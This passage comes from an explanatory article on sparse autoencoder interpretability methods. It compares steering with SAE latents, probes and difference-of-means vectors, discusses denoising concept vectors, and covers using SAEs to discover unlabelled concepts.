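Some of these differences probably matter little. Changing a latent's strength from *z* to *α* adds (*α* − *z*) times its column. Since a latent is inactive on most tokens, *z* is usually zero, and this is the same as adding *α* times the column. When Jørgensen and Hansen tried SAEs with more active latents, steering was about as good. They also present choosing a separate strength for each latent as a change from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues also report choosing a separate strength for each concept.

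How the latents are named and selected seems to matter more. Prompting also scored higher with the new tags, so they were easier concepts to write about. But with these tags the SAE scored almost as high as prompting on the concept score, which measures only whether the concept appears in the answer, while with Neuronpedia's descriptions it had scored much lower than prompting. Selection also had a separate effect, since the selected latents steered better than random ones even when both kept their Neuronpedia descriptions.

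Dropping the output score from the selection made only a modest difference. This partly conflicts with Arad and colleagues' finding that latents chosen by what activates them steer poorly. The discrepancy may be because a latent whose activation tracks a tag across many posts is responding to a topic, while a latent tied to a few words can also have a high input score.

The paper's full title ends "Sparse Autoencoders *can* outperform simple baselines", but the evidence for this is indirect. Prompting still did better overall. The SAE scores are well above AxBench's difference-of-means score, but AxBench used harder, unfiltered concepts. A fair comparison would calculate a difference of means from the same forum posts and use it to steer towards the same tags. The result also comes from the best-matching latents, whereas AxBench tested typical labelled ones. The same procedure did not steer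 Llama-3.1-8B well.

This kind of steering can be coarse. With a latent for alcohol turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French but then warned against excessive drinking, and the answer scored 1.5. With a latent for China turned up, it described Beijing when asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, and the answer scored 0. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" to the model. They think it is less useful in products than in research, where it can confirm that a latent's label is right.

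The scores also depend on the judge. Steering with a latent labelled "training" made the model fill its answer with the word "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth, but the judge scored the answer 0 on whether it included the concept.

### Turning a probe on latents into a steering vector

Researchers can combine the two methods by using labels to choose latents and the decoder to turn them into a direction. They first train a probe on latent strengths with an L1 penalty, so that most weights become zero. They then replace each remaining latent by its decoder column *w*:

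$$v = \beta_1 w_1 + \beta_2 w_2 + \cdots + \beta_k w_k$$

In the earlier example with food and colour, the probe on hidden states was (0.8, −0.6), and adding it reduced colour. If an SAE has learned both concepts correctly, a probe on its latents needs only the food latent. The resulting direction is (1, 0), which adds food without changing colour. This method also produces a list of latents that a person can inspect and edit.

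The conversion can go wrong if the SAE has no food latent. Suppose one latent fires at 1 on all foods and tools, and another fires at 1 only on tools. Subtracting the second latent's strength from the first's identifies food perfectly, so the probe's weights are 1 and −1. The resulting vector pushes the hidden state away from tools, even though the tool latent is 0 on foods, not negative. A probe on latents can therefore have the same problem as a probe on hidden states, because its weights are chosen to detect the category.

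In one trial of this method on Gemma 2-2B, a probe for texts about AI and computers kept 82 of about 16,000 latents and classified 23 of 26 held-out sentences correctly. Many of the 82 had plausible descriptions, such as software architecture, but one with a negative weight was described as being about fortune cookies. Steering strongly away from the concept made the model call itself "a woman of the wind". The trial did not compare the probe's vector with one from an ordinary probe or a difference of means, so it doesn't show whether the method works better than either.

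### Cleaning a vector with selected latents

In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured the gain from a related method. They ranked latents by the difference in average strength between positive and negative examples, divided by the sum of the two groups' variances. They then multiplied the strengths of the top *k* latents by a factor *m* between 10 and 100, rebuilt the hidden states and added back the SAE's original error. Finally, they trained a probe on the altered hidden states or calculated a difference of means from them.

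For the difference of means, we can write out what this does. Each altered hidden state is the original plus (*m* − 1) times the selected latents' contributions, so the new vector is:

$$v' = (\mu_+ - \mu_-) + (m-1)\sum_{i \in \text{top } k} \left(\bar z_i^{+} - \bar z_i^{-}\right) w_i$$

The sum is the part of the original difference that comes from the selected latents. With *m* = 100, the method makes this part 100 times as large, which doesn't remove noise but makes everything else relatively small. The weights in this sum are differences in average strength, which makes them better suited to steering than a probe's weights.

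The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The success rate is the share of 50 prompts on which the model shows the desired behaviour with steering, minus the share on which it does so without steering, so it can be negative.

| Concept | Probe | Cleaned probe | Difference of means | Cleaned difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 10% | 22% | 18% | 24% |
| Corrigibility | 6% | 20% | 28% | 30% |
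| Preference for immediate reward | 14% | 18% | 12% | 18% |
| Amazon reviews | 18% | 22% | 38% | 44% |
| Political speech | 12% | 22% | 20% | 36% |
| Twitter sentiment | −2% | 8% | −2% | 2% |
| Average | 9.7% | 18.7% | 19.0% | 25.7% |

Cleaning helped in all 12 comparisons, by 2 to 16 points. Before cleaning, the difference of means was about twice as successful as the probe on average, and the cleaned probe only matched the uncleaned difference of means.

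With 50 prompts, each one counts for two points, so a gain of 6 points comes from three prompts. The cleaned vectors also had two extra settings, *k* and *m*, with 35 combinations to try. If Zhao and colleagues chose the best combination using the same 50 prompts, some of the gain is due to luck. In a further test, they amplified latents outside the top *k*. This generally lowered the success rate, as expected if the selected latents contain the concept, but sometimes made little difference.

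None of the six concepts is a category of words. For a category such as food or body parts, the plain difference of means may contain less noise to begin with, because words that clearly belong to the category are easier to find than texts that are clearly sycophantic.

### Finding concepts that nobody has labelled

AxBench and the 113 tasks both use concepts that somebody has already named. Peng and colleagues argue that this puts SAEs at a disadvantage, because SAEs are most useful for finding concepts that the researcher couldn't have specified. A researcher can train a probe to detect whether a headline is about protests, but only after choosing protests as the concept. If the researcher instead wants to know what makes people click on headlines, an SAE can provide thousands of candidate concepts to test.

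In a 2025 study that Peng and colleagues cite, researchers used an SAE to generate hypotheses about what predicts an outcome, such as clicks on a headline. They trained the SAE on vectors that each represent a whole text, picked the latents that best predicted the outcome, and had a language model describe them. This method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than topic models, word counts or prompting a language model for ideas did, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

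In their other main example, researchers gave a language model the first line of a poem, ending in "grab it", and the model completed the rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers used a method closely related to SAEs and found that a unit for "rabbit" was active before the model started the second line. Further interventions supported the conclusion that the model had planned the rhyme. A probe for "rabbit" might have detected the same thing, but someone would have had to guess in advance that they should look for "rabbit".

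An unreliable latent also does less harm in this kind of work. A food latent that misses half of all foods is a poor detector, but it can still lead a researcher to suspect that headlines about food get more clicks. The researcher can then check by labeling the headlines for food directly, without the latent.

AxBench gives some support to this argument, because the probes that beat SAE latents at detection were trained on its 500 concepts, which came from descriptions of those latents. One practical approach is therefore to use an SAE to find candidate categories, then train a probe or calculate a difference of means for each one that turns out to matter.

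Kantamneni and colleagues found more mixed evidence when they used latents to look for faults in datasets. A latent for ungrammatical text fired on many sentences labelled as correct, and a majority vote of three language models suggested that a quarter of the labels in that dataset were wrong. Using another latent, which fired mainly on full stops, they found that AI-written texts in a different dataset ended with a full stop more often than human ones. They could also find both faults with ordinary logistic regression by examining the texts on which it scored highest.

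On the mislabelled sentences, however, the single latent was much more accurate than logistic regression. This is probably because logistic regression could use its thousands of weights to learn the wrong labels, while the latent's direction was set without using those labels.

Peng and colleagues accept that some researchers will consider known concepts more important. Someone who wants a model to stop being sycophantic, for example, already knows the concept and needs the best way to act on it. After the two large negative studies, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would make SAE research a lower priority.

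Discovery also depends more on the descriptions of latents than detection does. In the 113 tasks, one latent identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The wrong description does no harm in detection if researchers use labelled examples to choose the latent. But if the same latent had predicted clicks on headlines, a researcher would have tested whether headlines about scientists get more clicks, probably found no effect, and missed the link with Italy.
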